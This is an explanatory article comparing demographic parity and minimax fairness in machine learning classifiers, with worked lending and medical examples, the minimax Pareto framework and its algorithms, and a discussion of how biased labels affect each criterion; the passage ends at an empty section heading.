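# Demographic parity and minimax fairness: when equal decision rates and worst-group accuracy conflict, and what biased data changes

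## The two criteria and what each one measures

Demographic parity and minimax fairness are two criteria for group fairness, meaning how fairly a predictive model treats different parts of the population, such as men and women, age bands or ethnic groups. A model satisfies demographic parity when it gives positive decisions, such as loan approvals, to every group at the same rate. A model is minimax fair when, of all the models a developer could use, it has the smallest error on its worst-served group.

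Interest in fairness criteria grew as institutions began to base decisions on statistical predictions. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) lists lending, hiring, pretrial detention, child maltreatment screening and public health among the fields where this already happens. Researchers have since proposed dozens of criteria, many of which conflict. A model that meets demographic parity can still be inaccurate for one group, and achieving the lowest possible worst-group error can mean approving one group far more often than another.

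### Inputs, labels and losses

A bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, and a hospital uses one to decide whose scan shows a disease. The inputs X are what the institution knows about a person at the time: income and credit history for the bank, or the pixels of the scan for the hospital. The label Y is the outcome to predict. For the bank, Y = 1 if the applicant repays and Y = 0 if the applicant defaults. For the hospital, Y = 1 if the patient has the disease. A is the person's group. The predictor h gives a prediction Ŷ = h(X), where Ŷ = 1 means the bank approves the loan or the hospital flags the scan.

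Most loan applicants want a positive prediction, whatever their chance of repaying, while a patient wants a correct diagnosis and gains nothing from a positive one as such. Much of the disagreement between the criteria comes from this difference in what a positive prediction means to the person receiving it.

The inputs may or may not include A. Leaving it out changes less than one might expect, because other inputs often reveal it. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of retinal photographs, from which a model can predict a patient's gender with very high accuracy.

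The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose label is positive:

P(Y = 1 | A = a)

Base rates can be similar across groups or very different. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine learning fairness notions*, contrast diabetes, which is typically about as common in men as in women, with prostate cancer, where the rates differ enormously.

To compare models, the developer also needs a price for mistakes. A loss function ℓ(ŷ, y) assigns a cost to predicting ŷ when the label is y. The simplest choice charges 1 for any wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A hospital might instead charge ten for a missed disease and one for a false alarm. The group risk is the expected loss of a model on the members of one group:

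R_a(h) = E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) | A = a ]

With the simple loss, the group risk is just the group's error rate.

Unconstrained training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, fits the model to the lowest average loss over the n people in the training data, with no fairness condition:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average equals the sum of the group risks, each weighted by the group's share of the data. A group that makes up 5 percent of the data therefore gets 5 percent of the weight, so training can leave that group with a high risk while raising the average only slightly.

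### The criteria and their formulas

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity or independence, requires the rate of positive predictions to be the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), for all groups a and b

Practitioners usually allow approval rates to differ somewhat between groups. One common version of the criterion requires the lower rate to be at least 80 percent of the higher one. *Classification* connects this threshold with the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of disparate impact, the legal doctrine on practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever their intent.

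Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take the label into account. Equal opportunity requires people whose label is positive to receive a positive prediction at the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

For the bank, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The rate in the formula is the true positive rate. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people whose label is negative, so that false positive rates match as well:

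P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Risk parity requires the group risks to be equal:

R_a(h) = R_b(h), for all groups a and b

With the simple loss, this criterion means that the model is wrong equally often in every group. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic tool that should be equally accurate for patients of every race and gender. How far a model falls short depends on how the gap is measured. Error rates of 1 and 2 percent differ by only one percentage point, but one is double the other, so *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) measures disparity by the ratio.

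Minimax fairness drops the demand for equality. It consists in choosing, from the set H of available models, the model whose largest group risk is as small as possible:

minimise, over h in H, the value of max_a R_a(h)

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, introduced minimax fairness to classification, with the added condition that no available model lowers one group's risk without raising another's. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, distinguish it from risk parity because it minimises the maximum loss across groups rather than equalising group losses. Minimax fairness therefore allows a gap in risk between groups if closing it would not lower the risk of the worse-off group.

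### A worked example

Suppose 100 people in group a and 100 in group b apply for loans. In group a 60 would repay, and in group b 40 would, so the base rates are 60 and 40 percent. The bank can choose between two models and a coin toss. The table below gives invented results for each, with expected counts for the coin toss.

| Model | Group | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Refused, would repay | Refused, would default | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Error rate |
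|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | a | 54 | 4 | 6 | 36 | 58% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Model 1 | b | 36 | 6 | 4 | 54 | 42% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Model 2 | a | 48 | 2 | 12 | 38 | 50% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Model 2 | b | 37 | 13 | 3 | 47 | 50% | 92.5% | 21.7% | 16% |
| Coin toss | a | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin toss | b | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

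Under Model 1, the bank approves 58 of the 100 people in group a, an approval rate of 58%. It approves 54 of the 60 who would repay, a true positive rate of 90%, and 4 of the 40 who would default, a false positive rate of 10%. Its errors are the 4 approved people who would default and the 6 refused people who would repay, an error rate of 10%.

Model 1 fails demographic parity. Its approval rate in group b is 72 percent of the rate in group a, so it also misses the 80 percent threshold. But it satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and risk parity, and its worst-group error of 10 percent is the lowest available, so it is the minimax choice. Model 2 satisfies demographic parity but fails the other criteria, with a worst-group error of 16 percent.

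The coin toss satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and risk parity, even though it is useless. Hardt and colleagues note that any predictor that ignores the person's data trivially satisfies equalized odds. All four criteria compare groups, so a model can meet them by being equally bad for everyone. Minimax fairness depends on how large the error is, so it rules out the coin toss.

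An auditor can check demographic parity from a list of one model's decisions and the applicants' groups, but to call Model 1 minimax fair, the auditor has to know the other available models' error rates for each group. If the bank later finds a model with error rates of 8 and 9 percent, Model 1 stops being the minimax choice even though its decisions haven't changed.

Targeting worst-group performance does not necessarily improve parity outside invented examples either, according to experiments reported in the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025). The survey also describes research in which better worst-group performance improved measures such as equalized odds. Both findings are consistent with the table, where Model 1 has the best worst-group error and satisfies equalized odds but has unequal approval rates.

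### Decisions, losses and labels

The formula for demographic parity does not include the label Y. Mitchell and colleagues sort criteria by whether they use outcomes. "Equal decision measures" depend only on decisions, while "equal prediction measures" depend on how decisions match outcomes. Minimax fairness belongs with the measures that need outcomes, because a loss compares a prediction with a label.

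Some papers write both kinds of criterion in a single notation, which can hide the difference between them. *No-Free-Fairness* treats error parity and demographic parity alike as comparisons of group risks under different losses. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) shows how this works for demographic parity. It replaces the true label in the loss with a constant, so that ℓ(h(x), y) becomes ℓ(h(x), +1). Demographic parity fits the formula for a risk only because this substitution removes the label. Every refusal then counts as an error, including the refusal of someone who would have defaulted, so a group's "risk" is its refusal rate.

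Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons to use a criterion that ignores outcome labels: people may prefer one decision whatever their outcome would be, the outcome may be unobserved or poorly measured, and the link between group and outcome may seem unfair even where the data record it correctly. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend demographic parity where labels are untrustworthy, such as when arrests are used to measure crime and the police patrol minority areas more heavily. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) notes that an auditor who cannot obtain the true outcomes, for privacy or ownership reasons, can still compute a metric that uses only predictions.

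Demographic parity also has an obvious drawback. Suppose the bank uses Model 2 for group a and tosses a coin for group b. Both approval rates are still 50 percent, so parity holds, but the error rate is 14 percent in group a and 50 percent in group b. Hardt and colleagues object to parity because it permits a lender to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another. They note that this can happen without malice when there is little training data on one group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which a decision maker picks unqualified members of a group to build a case against admitting more of them later. The criterion hardly makes sense for the hospital. A prostate cancer model that flagged women as often as men would be wrong about nearly every woman it flagged. Makhlouf and colleagues call parity of positive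 predictions "meaningless" for disease prediction.

Minimax fairness has the opposite weakness, because it relies on the labels being correct. Martinez and colleagues explicitly assume that discrimination has not affected the training labels. Suppose instead that the bank's records wrongly list as defaulters ten of the 36 repayers whom Model 1 approves in group b. Measured against the records, the model's error rate in group b rises from 10 to 20 percent, though its decisions have not changed. A second model that makes the same decisions, except that it refuses those ten people, has an error rate in group b of 10 percent on the records but 20 percent in reality. A developer who minimises the worst recorded error will pick the second model, which turns away ten creditworthy applicants.

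Changing the records would not have changed the approval rates. They stay at 58 and 42 percent for Model 1, and the model that refuses the ten people has a wider gap, at 58 and 32 percent. Training under a parity condition still uses labels to decide whom to approve within each group, but wrong labels cannot change whether the finished model passes the parity test. They can change whether it passes equal opportunity or equalized odds, because both condition on Y. *Classification* extends this concern to supervised learning in general and concludes that, where people cannot agree on an adequate target variable, the right action may be to suspend its use.

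### Biased data and the question it raises

The example with the faulty records involves two distributions that the formulas don't distinguish. The training distribution is the population the data came from, with its labels as recorded. The target distribution is the population and labels on which the model should do well. Every probability and risk above can differ between the two.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, model two kinds of bias in training data. Under-representation bias means that people from one group are missing from the data more often than they should be; in their model, the missing people are those with positive labels. Label bias means that the recorded labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group; in their model, some positive members of the disadvantaged group are recorded as negative. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues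 (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, flip labels in a similar way but model under-representation by removing members of the disadvantaged group whatever their label. Removing only positives lowers the group's base rate in the data, whereas removing people at random leaves it about the same.

Lending data can be biased because a bank sees repayment only for the applicants it approved. Mitchell and colleagues point out that credit records can also understate the reliability of immigrant communities that have historically borrowed informally, because the records count only formal loans. They treat societal bias as a separate problem, in which the data accurately describe an unjust world.

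Different kinds of bias distort different criteria. Wrong labels don't affect demographic parity, but missing people can. If half of the would-be repayers in group b were missing from the data at random, Model 1 would approve 24 of the remaining 80 people, or 30 percent, compared with 42 percent of the full group. Its error rate would be 10 percent either way, because it errs equally often on repayers and defaulters.

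In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied fair representation learning, which trains a model so that its internal features carry no information about the group, which produces demographic parity. They proved a limit on what the method can achieve when training and test data come from the same distribution. For this result, they defined dataset bias narrowly, to mean that features tied to the group help to predict the label even once the features tied to the task are known. As "one interpretation" of the result, they wrote that "group fairness metrics such as demographic parity are not aligned with minimax fairness" under such bias.

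The same paper distinguishes research that enforces parity from research that seeks the best performance for each group, either on data like the training data or on a target distribution free of the bias. It takes no position on which aim is legitimate, so it leaves open whether the misalignment makes demographic parity a wrong target or a target for a different purpose.

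## The minimax Pareto framework

Jones and colleagues judge demographic parity by whether it serves minimax fairness, so it matters what a minimax model achieves for each group. Martinez and colleagues worked this out by treating fairness as a problem with several objectives. Each group's risk is a separate quantity to minimise, and the groups can compete, because a change to the model that helps one group may hurt another. With k groups, a model h has a risk vector:

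(R_1(h), R_2(h), ..., R_k(h))

Unconstrained training reduces this vector to one average, whereas Martinez and colleagues keep each group's risk separate. They discard a model if another model lowers the risk for some group without raising it for any other. From the remaining models, they choose the one with the lowest worst-group risk.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose a bank has many applicants whose files look identical, and it doesn't know which group each applicant belongs to. It must give them all the same predicted probability of repayment, q. In group a, 90 percent of these applicants would repay, and in group b, 60 percent would.

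The classifiers in the framework output probabilities like q rather than yes-or-no decisions. One suitable loss is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what actually happened. With two possible outcomes, an applicant who repays adds a loss of 2(1 − q)² and one who defaults adds 2q². The group risks in this invented example are:

| Prediction q | Risk of group a | Risk of group b |
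|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.660 |
| 0.84 | 0.187 | 0.595 |
| 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.525 |
| 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.480 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

One model dominates another if it gives no group a higher risk and gives at least one group a lower risk. Here q = 0.90 dominates q = 1.00, because both groups do better under it, and q = 0.60 dominates q = 0.50. Between 0.60 and 0.90, raising q helps group a and hurts group b, so none of these predictions dominates another. They make up the Pareto front, the set of models that no available model dominates. Models on the front are called Pareto optimal. Martinez and colleagues describe such a model as doing "no unnecessary harm", since any available model that lowers one group's risk raises another's.

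The minimax Pareto fair classifier is the model on the front whose largest group risk is smallest. For the bank, this is q = 0.60, with risks of 0.360 and 0.480.

The Pareto condition breaks ties between models with the same worst-group risk. Suppose the bank learns who belongs to group a and gives those applicants a worse prediction of about 0.51, while group b keeps 0.60. Both groups' risks are now 0.480. The worst-group risk is unchanged, so the minimax condition alone does not rule out the new model, even though that model hurts group a without helping group b.

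### The risk plane

When there are two groups, a developer can plot each model as a point, with group a's risk on the horizontal axis and group b's on the vertical axis. Points further down and to the left are better. The bank's front is a curve that starts at (0.180, 0.660), where the prediction is optimal for group a, and runs down and to the right to (0.360, 0.480), where it is optimal for group b.

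The utopia point combines the lowest risk achievable for each group separately. In the example it lies at (0.180, 0.480), below and to the left of the front, and no single value of q achieves it. The equal-risk line is the diagonal where both groups have the same risk. The bank's whole front lies above this line because group b's repayments are harder to predict than group a's. The minimax point is the end of the front nearest the line.

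To get from there to the diagonal, the bank has to leave the front. It can predict 0.50 for everybody, which raises both risks to 0.500, or it can raise only group a's risk. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) note in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* that this is known in law and ethics as "leveling-down" and that a substantial literature criticises it. Levelling down means reaching equality by making a better-off group worse off while the worse-off group gains nothing.

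Martinez and colleagues plot a simulated example with the same shape, in which labels follow a simple threshold rule 70 percent of the time in one group and 95 percent of the time in the other. Under their settings, the lowest achievable risks, measured by Brier score, work out to 0.42 and 0.095, while the minimax model's risks are about 0.42 and 0.35. Closing the gap would mean raising the second group's risk from 0.35 to 0.42, with no benefit to the first.

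With two groups, the Pareto optimal model with the smallest gap between risks is also the minimax model. Moving along the front lowers one risk and raises the other, so the gap shrinks as the worse risk falls. With three groups, the model with the smallest gap can differ from the minimax model. Suppose one Pareto optimal model has risks of 10, 25 and 30 percent, and another has risks of 20, 20 and 32 percent. The second model has a smaller gap (12 points compared with 20) but a higher worst-group risk (32 percent compared with 30).

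### What equal risks cost

Some Pareto fronts contain a model with equal group risks. Martinez and colleagues prove (Lemma 3.1) that such a model is always the minimax model. Suppose it gives every group a risk of 0.30. If another model had a worst-group risk of 0.28, every group would have a lower risk under that model, so the first model could not be Pareto optimal. A developer who can equalise risks without leaving the front therefore has no conflict between risk parity and minimax fairness.

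A second result (Lemma 3.2) covers the case where the front misses the line. If a model h_E gives every group the same risk and h* is the minimax Pareto fair model, then for every group a:

R_a(h_E) ≥ max_b R_b(h*) ≥ R_a(h*)

All groups have the same risk under h_E, so this common risk is also its worst-group risk. No available model has a lower worst-group risk than h*, so every group's risk under h* is at most the common risk of h_E. No group therefore does better under the equal-risk model. The bank's only equal-risk prediction is 0.50, and both groups have higher risks under it than under 0.60.

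Martinez and colleagues leave the choice between the two models to policymakers. If the law requires equal risks, they recommend starting from the minimax model and worsening predictions for the better-served groups until all risks match. They recommend this because it leaves no group worse off than an equal-risk model from the original set would.

Diana and colleagues compared minimax and equal-error models on real data. They used COMPAS, a dataset of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. With groups defined by race and by sex, the minimax model's worst group error was about 0.325, and some groups had errors as low as 0.295. An algorithm that equalises errors put every group between 0.38 and 0.39. On bicycle rental data from Seoul, with the seasons as groups, equalising errors raised the error in winter and autumn to the level of the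 worst season without lowering it in any season.

These figures are for the training data. Neither algorithm can minimise classification error exactly, so some of the COMPAS difference may come from the solver rather than from requiring equality, but the difference is in the direction the lemma predicts.

Lemma 3.2 concerns equal risks, not equal approval rates. Like an equal-risk model, a model that satisfies demographic parity can't have a lower worst-group risk than the minimax model from the same set. But it can have a lower risk than the minimax model for one of the better-served groups, which an equal-risk model never does. The lemma is therefore a stronger argument against risk parity than against demographic parity.

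### Reaching the front by weighting groups

A developer who wants the minimax model needs a way to produce models on the front. The simplest is to minimise a weighted average of the group risks:

minimise, over h in H, Σ_a μ_a R_a(h)

The weights μ_a are positive and add up to 1. Any such weights give a solution on the front, because a model that dominated it would have a lower weighted average. If group a makes up 80 percent of the bank's applicants, unconstrained training amounts to weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and gives q = 0.84. Balanced sampling, which trains the model on the same number of examples from each group, amounts to weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and gives q = 0.75.

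Martinez and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that under convexity the converse also holds, so every point of the front solves the weighted problem for some choice of weights. Solving the weighted problem is like pushing a ruler towards the front from the side of the origin, with the weights setting its slope. If the front is convex, bulging towards the origin, the ruler can touch any point on it at some slope, but if the front has a dent, the ruler rests on the dent's two edges and never touches the points inside.

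The theorem rules out dents under two conditions. The set of models must be convex, meaning that averaging the outputs of any two available models gives another available model. The risks must also be convex, so that the averaged model's risk is no higher than the average of the two risks. The Brier score and cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, both meet this second condition. Martinez and colleagues argue that neural networks form a convex set because a large enough network can approximate any function, including the average of two others. Logistic regression models do not form a convex set, because the average of two logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve.

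The theorem requires positive weights, but the bank's minimax prediction of exactly 0.60 lies at an end of the front, where group a has zero weight. Positive weights can only give predictions arbitrarily close to 0.60.

With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, Martinez and colleagues also obtain a formula for the solution (Theorem 4.2). For both the Brier score and cross-entropy, the best predictor for weights μ is:

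h_μ(x) = Σ_a μ_a p(x|a) p(y|x, a) / Σ_a μ_a p(x|a)

Here p(x|a) measures how common the inputs x are in group a, and p(y|x, a) is the probability of each label for members of group a with those inputs. The formula averages each group's own best predictions, and a group counts for more where its weight is higher and where x is more common in it. This is because weighting the groups is equivalent to training on a population with a different mix of groups, and under either loss the best prediction for any population is the true probability of each label given x in that population.

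Substituting the formula into the Brier score splits each group's risk in two:

R_a = E[ ‖δ_Y − p(y|X, a)‖² | A = a ] + E[ ‖p(y|X, a) − h_μ(X)‖² | A = a ]

δ_Y is the true label written as a list of zeros with a single 1. The first term is irreducible, because it would remain even if the model served only group a and predicted its probabilities perfectly. The second term is the loss from compromising between groups, measured as the squared distance between group a's true probabilities and the shared model's predictions. At q = 0.75, group b's risk is 0.525, of which 0.480 is irreducible and 0.045 comes from compromise. Cross-entropy splits the same way, into the remaining uncertainty about the label and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

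Changing the weights affects only the compromise term. If a hospital's scans reveal little about a disease in one group, giving that group more weight in training cannot fix the problem, but a better scan could.

### When no compromise is necessary

In two situations, the compromise term disappears for every group, whatever the weights, and the front shrinks to the utopia point (Lemma 4.3). In the first, the label does not depend on the group once the inputs are known. For example, if applicants with the same file are equally likely to repay in both groups, the formula averages identical predictions. In the second, the inputs determine the group, so each x occurs in only one group and the average contains only that group's prediction.

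The bank reaches the utopia point if applicants' files start to reveal their group. It then predicts 0.90 for group a and 0.60 for group b, with risks of 0.180 and 0.480. Neither group could have a lower risk, so the conflict between their risks is gone. But if the bank lends only to people with a predicted repayment probability above 75 percent, it now approves everybody in group a and nobody in group b, which is the largest possible gap in approval rates. When the files did not reveal the group, all applicants got the same prediction, so demographic parity held whatever that prediction was.

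The utopia point doesn't guarantee equal risks either, because group b's repayments remain harder to predict. Martinez and colleagues conclude that the developer can equalise the risks only by choosing a worse model or finding better inputs.

All weights lead to the same predictions in these situations, so unconstrained training already produces the minimax model. This is consistent with later findings that ordinary training often matches minimax training. However, the lemma assumes unlimited data. When a group is small, a real model may fall well short of the utopia point because it has too few examples from that group to learn from.

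### Searching for the right weights

When the groups have to compromise, the developer must find the weights that give the minimax model. Martinez and colleagues propose an algorithm for this called APStar (Approximate Projection onto Star Sets). It needs only a way to train a model for given weights and a way to measure each group's risk, which it measures on held-out validation data.

APStar starts by training a model with initial group weights and recording its worst-group risk as the target to beat. It then finds the groups whose current risk is at or above the target, shifts some weight towards them and trains again. If the new worst-group risk is below the target, APStar saves the model and lowers the target. The shifts shrink as the search goes on. In the setting Martinez and colleagues used in their experiments, the shifts cover a half, then a third, then a quarter of the distance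 to those groups. After a success, the algorithm can enlarge the next shift so that the search does not stall.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a regression problem, such as predicting how many days hospital patients will stay. Suppose three groups stay for 4, 6 and 12 days on average, but their records look identical. If stays vary equally within each group, the groups' risks differ only in the squared distance between each group's average and the prediction. The best prediction for a given set of weights is the weighted average of 4, 6 and 12. The table below shows the first steps from equal weights.

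| Step | Weights (a, b, c) | Prediction | Squared distance, a | Squared distance, b | Squared distance, c | Lowest worst value so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 7.33 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| 1 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 9.67 | 32.1 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.11, 0.44 | 7.78 | 14.3 | 3.2 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.08, 0.58 | 8.83 | 23.4 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
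| 4 | 0.47, 0.07, 0.47 | 7.87 | 15.0 | 3.5 | 17.1 | 17.1 |

Group c is worst off at the start, so APStar moves halfway towards giving it all the weight. This overshoots, and group a becomes the worst off, with a value above the target of 21.8. In step 2 the algorithm shifts weight towards group a and gets below the target. Steps 3 and 4 repeat the pattern with smaller moves. The search approaches a prediction of 8 days, at which groups a and c both have a squared distance of 16 and group b has 4.

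Diana and colleagues observe that minimax models generally equalise the errors of at least two groups, but not all. The bank is an exception because its Pareto front ends before the two groups' risks become equal.

The "star sets" in the algorithm's name are sets of weights, one for each group. A group's set contains all the weights that bring its risk below the current target. Shifting weight towards a group never moves the weights out of that group's set, and the minimax weights lie where all the sets overlap. Martinez and colleagues tested the search on a simulated problem with three groups, one slightly noisier than the others. The three risks converged to the same value, but the weights that produced it were unequal, so balanced sampling would not have found the minimax model. In simulations with randomly generated star sets, APStar needed far fewer iterations than random search.

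APStar can obtain a model for each set of weights in two ways. Joint estimation trains a single model on the weighted loss, which lets small groups benefit from patterns in other groups' data but requires a new training run whenever the weights change. Plug-in estimation learns the probabilities in the formula of Theorem 4.2 once and then uses them to compute the predictor for any weights. Each iteration therefore takes little computation, but the method requires a separate model for each group, plus another to predict the group. Neither version requires the person's group when making a prediction.

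### A game with a guarantee

Martinez and colleagues did not prove that APStar always converges, and acknowledge that it could cycle in unusual cases. Diana and colleagues replaced it with a method that has a convergence proof. They also criticise APStar for relying on knowledge of the underlying distributions, although only the plug-in version has to estimate them.

Their algorithm, MinimaxFair, is a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner trains the model with the lowest error under the current group weights. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by an exponential function of its error, so groups with high errors count more in the next round. For each prediction, the final predictor picks one of the models from all the rounds at random. With K groups, its worst-group error is within ε of the lowest possible after ln K / (2ε²) rounds. For 8 groups and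 a margin of one percentage point, that is about 10,400 rounds, each requiring a training run.

The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the exact best model every time. This is realistic for linear regression but not for minimising the number of misclassifications, for which Diana and colleagues call their method a principled heuristic.

A second version of the game caps every group's error at γ and minimises overall error under that cap, so a developer can see how much average accuracy is lost with each reduction in worst-group error. It can also cap false positive or false negative rates. Minimising the worst false positive rate on its own would be pointless, since a model that never predicts a positive has a rate of zero in every group, and a model that always predicts a positive has a false negative rate of zero. On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive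 rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Capping the rate at 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and forcing it to zero raised the error to 0.44.

Later work has mostly made the search faster or simpler. Abernethy and colleagues object to random predictors in decisions that strongly affect people, so they return a single model. At each step, their basic algorithm draws one example from the group that is currently worst off and adjusts the model to fit it. For convex losses, the optimisation error shrinks as 1/√T after T steps, and a more complex version improves this to 1/T. They also suggest mixing some of the general population into each group's data so that one very difficult group does not dominate training.

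Park, Vlaski and Hanzo (2025), in *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization*, instead search for a Pareto optimal point where the risks are equal once any preset weights on the objectives are applied. They use a generalisation of Lemma 3.1 to conclude that this is the minimax point. Their method scales well with the number of objectives, but it requires a point that meets both conditions. The bank example has no such point, so a search for equal risks could only end at the 0.50 prediction, which is worse for both groups.

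### The experiments of 2020

Martinez and colleagues compared their method with three older ones, all of which push a model towards demographic parity:

- Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, add a penalty to the training loss for mutual information between the prediction and the group. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it is zero when predictions are independent of the group.
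- Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, change the data instead. They alter the inputs so that nobody can predict the group from them, and leave the labels as they are.
- Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, limit the covariance between a person's group and their distance from the decision boundary, the line that separates positive from negative predictions. They use this as a workable substitute for the 80 percent rule.

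Zafar and colleagues designed the last of these to reduce differences in rates of positive decisions. Martinez and colleagues describe it as a method against "disparate mistreatment", or unequal error rates, but Zafar and colleagues refer readers to a companion paper for that problem.

The largest differences appeared on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The task was to use clinical notes from the first 48 hours to predict whether a patient would die. Martinez and colleagues formed eight groups by combining age (under or over 55), ethnicity (white or nonwhite) and outcome (survived or died). The table gives accuracy in percent, and the gap is the difference in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

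| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained training | 89.5 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Balanced sampling | 79.4 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Kamishima and colleagues | 89.3 | 25.1 | 76.4 |
| Feldman and colleagues | 88.6 | 28.7 | 72.1 |
| Zafar and colleagues | 86.2 | 32.0 | 62.9 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax Pareto, then equalised | 72.4 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

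The minimax model raised worst-group accuracy from 19.0 to 72.6 percent, while average accuracy fell by 13 points. The correction in the last row, based on the work of Hardt and colleagues, uses the patient's group to equalise accuracy. It narrowed the gap further but lowered average accuracy by almost four points and did not help the worst-off group, as expected from Lemma 3.2.

The choice of groups explains much of the improvement. Only about 11 percent of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everybody would be right about 89 percent of the time. The unconstrained model was only slightly more accurate, and it missed most of the deaths. Among patients over 55 who died, its accuracy was 19.0 percent for nonwhite patients and 21.2 percent for white patients, compared with about 99 percent for its best-served group. Accuracy differed mainly by whether patients died, not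 by ethnicity.

Martinez and colleagues made the outcome part of the group, which required the model to predict both deaths and survivals well. Balanced sampling, which corrects the same imbalance without a minimax search, achieved 48 of the 54 points of improvement, and the minimax search added the other six or so.

The comparison with the older methods is also uneven. Martinez and colleagues ran the methods of Kamishima and colleagues and of Zafar and colleagues with only age and ethnicity as group attributes. They had good reason to leave out the outcome, since making predictions independent of it would defeat the purpose of predicting it. But these methods were then not set up to correct the imbalance between deaths and survivals, which accounts for most of the minimax model's advantage. Martinez and colleagues also tuned all three older methods for the lowest worst-group cross-entropy,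 and reported accuracy, loss and calibration rather than rates of positive predictions. So readers can't tell from the results how close any of the methods came to demographic parity, or how much accuracy was lost in approaching it.

Martinez and colleagues used HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images, to study class balance. They treated the seven diagnoses as the groups because unconstrained training showed no significant discrimination by age or race. The minimax model raised accuracy on dermatofibroma, about 1 percent of the images, from 2.6 to 69.6 percent, but lowered accuracy on the most common lesion, two-thirds of the images, from 93.7 to 64.1 percent.

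The Adult dataset gives a better idea of what the method does for demographic groups. It comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When the groups were defined by sex, worst-group accuracy was 80.5 percent for unconstrained logistic regression, between 80.7 and 80.9 percent for the older methods, and between 81.0 and 81.5 percent for the minimax versions. The differences are at most one percentage point, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 people, the minimax models had the lowest worst-group cross-entropy, but results varied too much between data splits to rank the methods firmly.

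Men are the worst-served group on Adult. Their incomes are harder to predict, while every method was about 92 percent accurate for women, so a developer who minimises worst-group error will work on the predictions for men. Demographic parity instead treats women as the disadvantaged group, and a developer who enforces it will try to give them more positive predictions. Kamishima and colleagues report that about 30 percent of the men's records in this dataset have a high-income label, compared with 11 percent of the women's. Calders and Verwer, whose figures they cite, found that a simple classifier widened this gap from 19 to 34 percentage points in its predictions, and that removing sex from the inputs still left a gap of 28 points.

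### The assumption about labels

Every result in the framework depends on trustworthy training labels, because the labels determine which models are on the Pareto front and which harms count as unnecessary. If 90 percent of group b would repay but the records wrongly show 60 percent, the bank's minimax prediction of 0.60 is worse for both groups than the 0.84 from unconstrained training.

The assumption is easy to accept for MIMIC-III, where the label is whether a patient died, but harder to accept for COMPAS, where the data consist of arrests, which depend on policing as well as crime.

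The older methods start from the opposite concern, that the labels may be biased. Zafar and colleagues recommend proportional outcomes where past decisions were biased against certain groups, but warn that this standard can mislead where unbiased labels are available. They still assume that biased labels carry some information about the true ones, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn. Feldman and colleagues add that losing accuracy may be desirable if the accuracy came from reproducing discriminatory decisions. On that view, accuracy measured against the recorded labels cannot settle whether the minimax model or a parity method is fairer, because the two sides disagree about whether those labels are right.

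## What demographic parity costs when base rates differ

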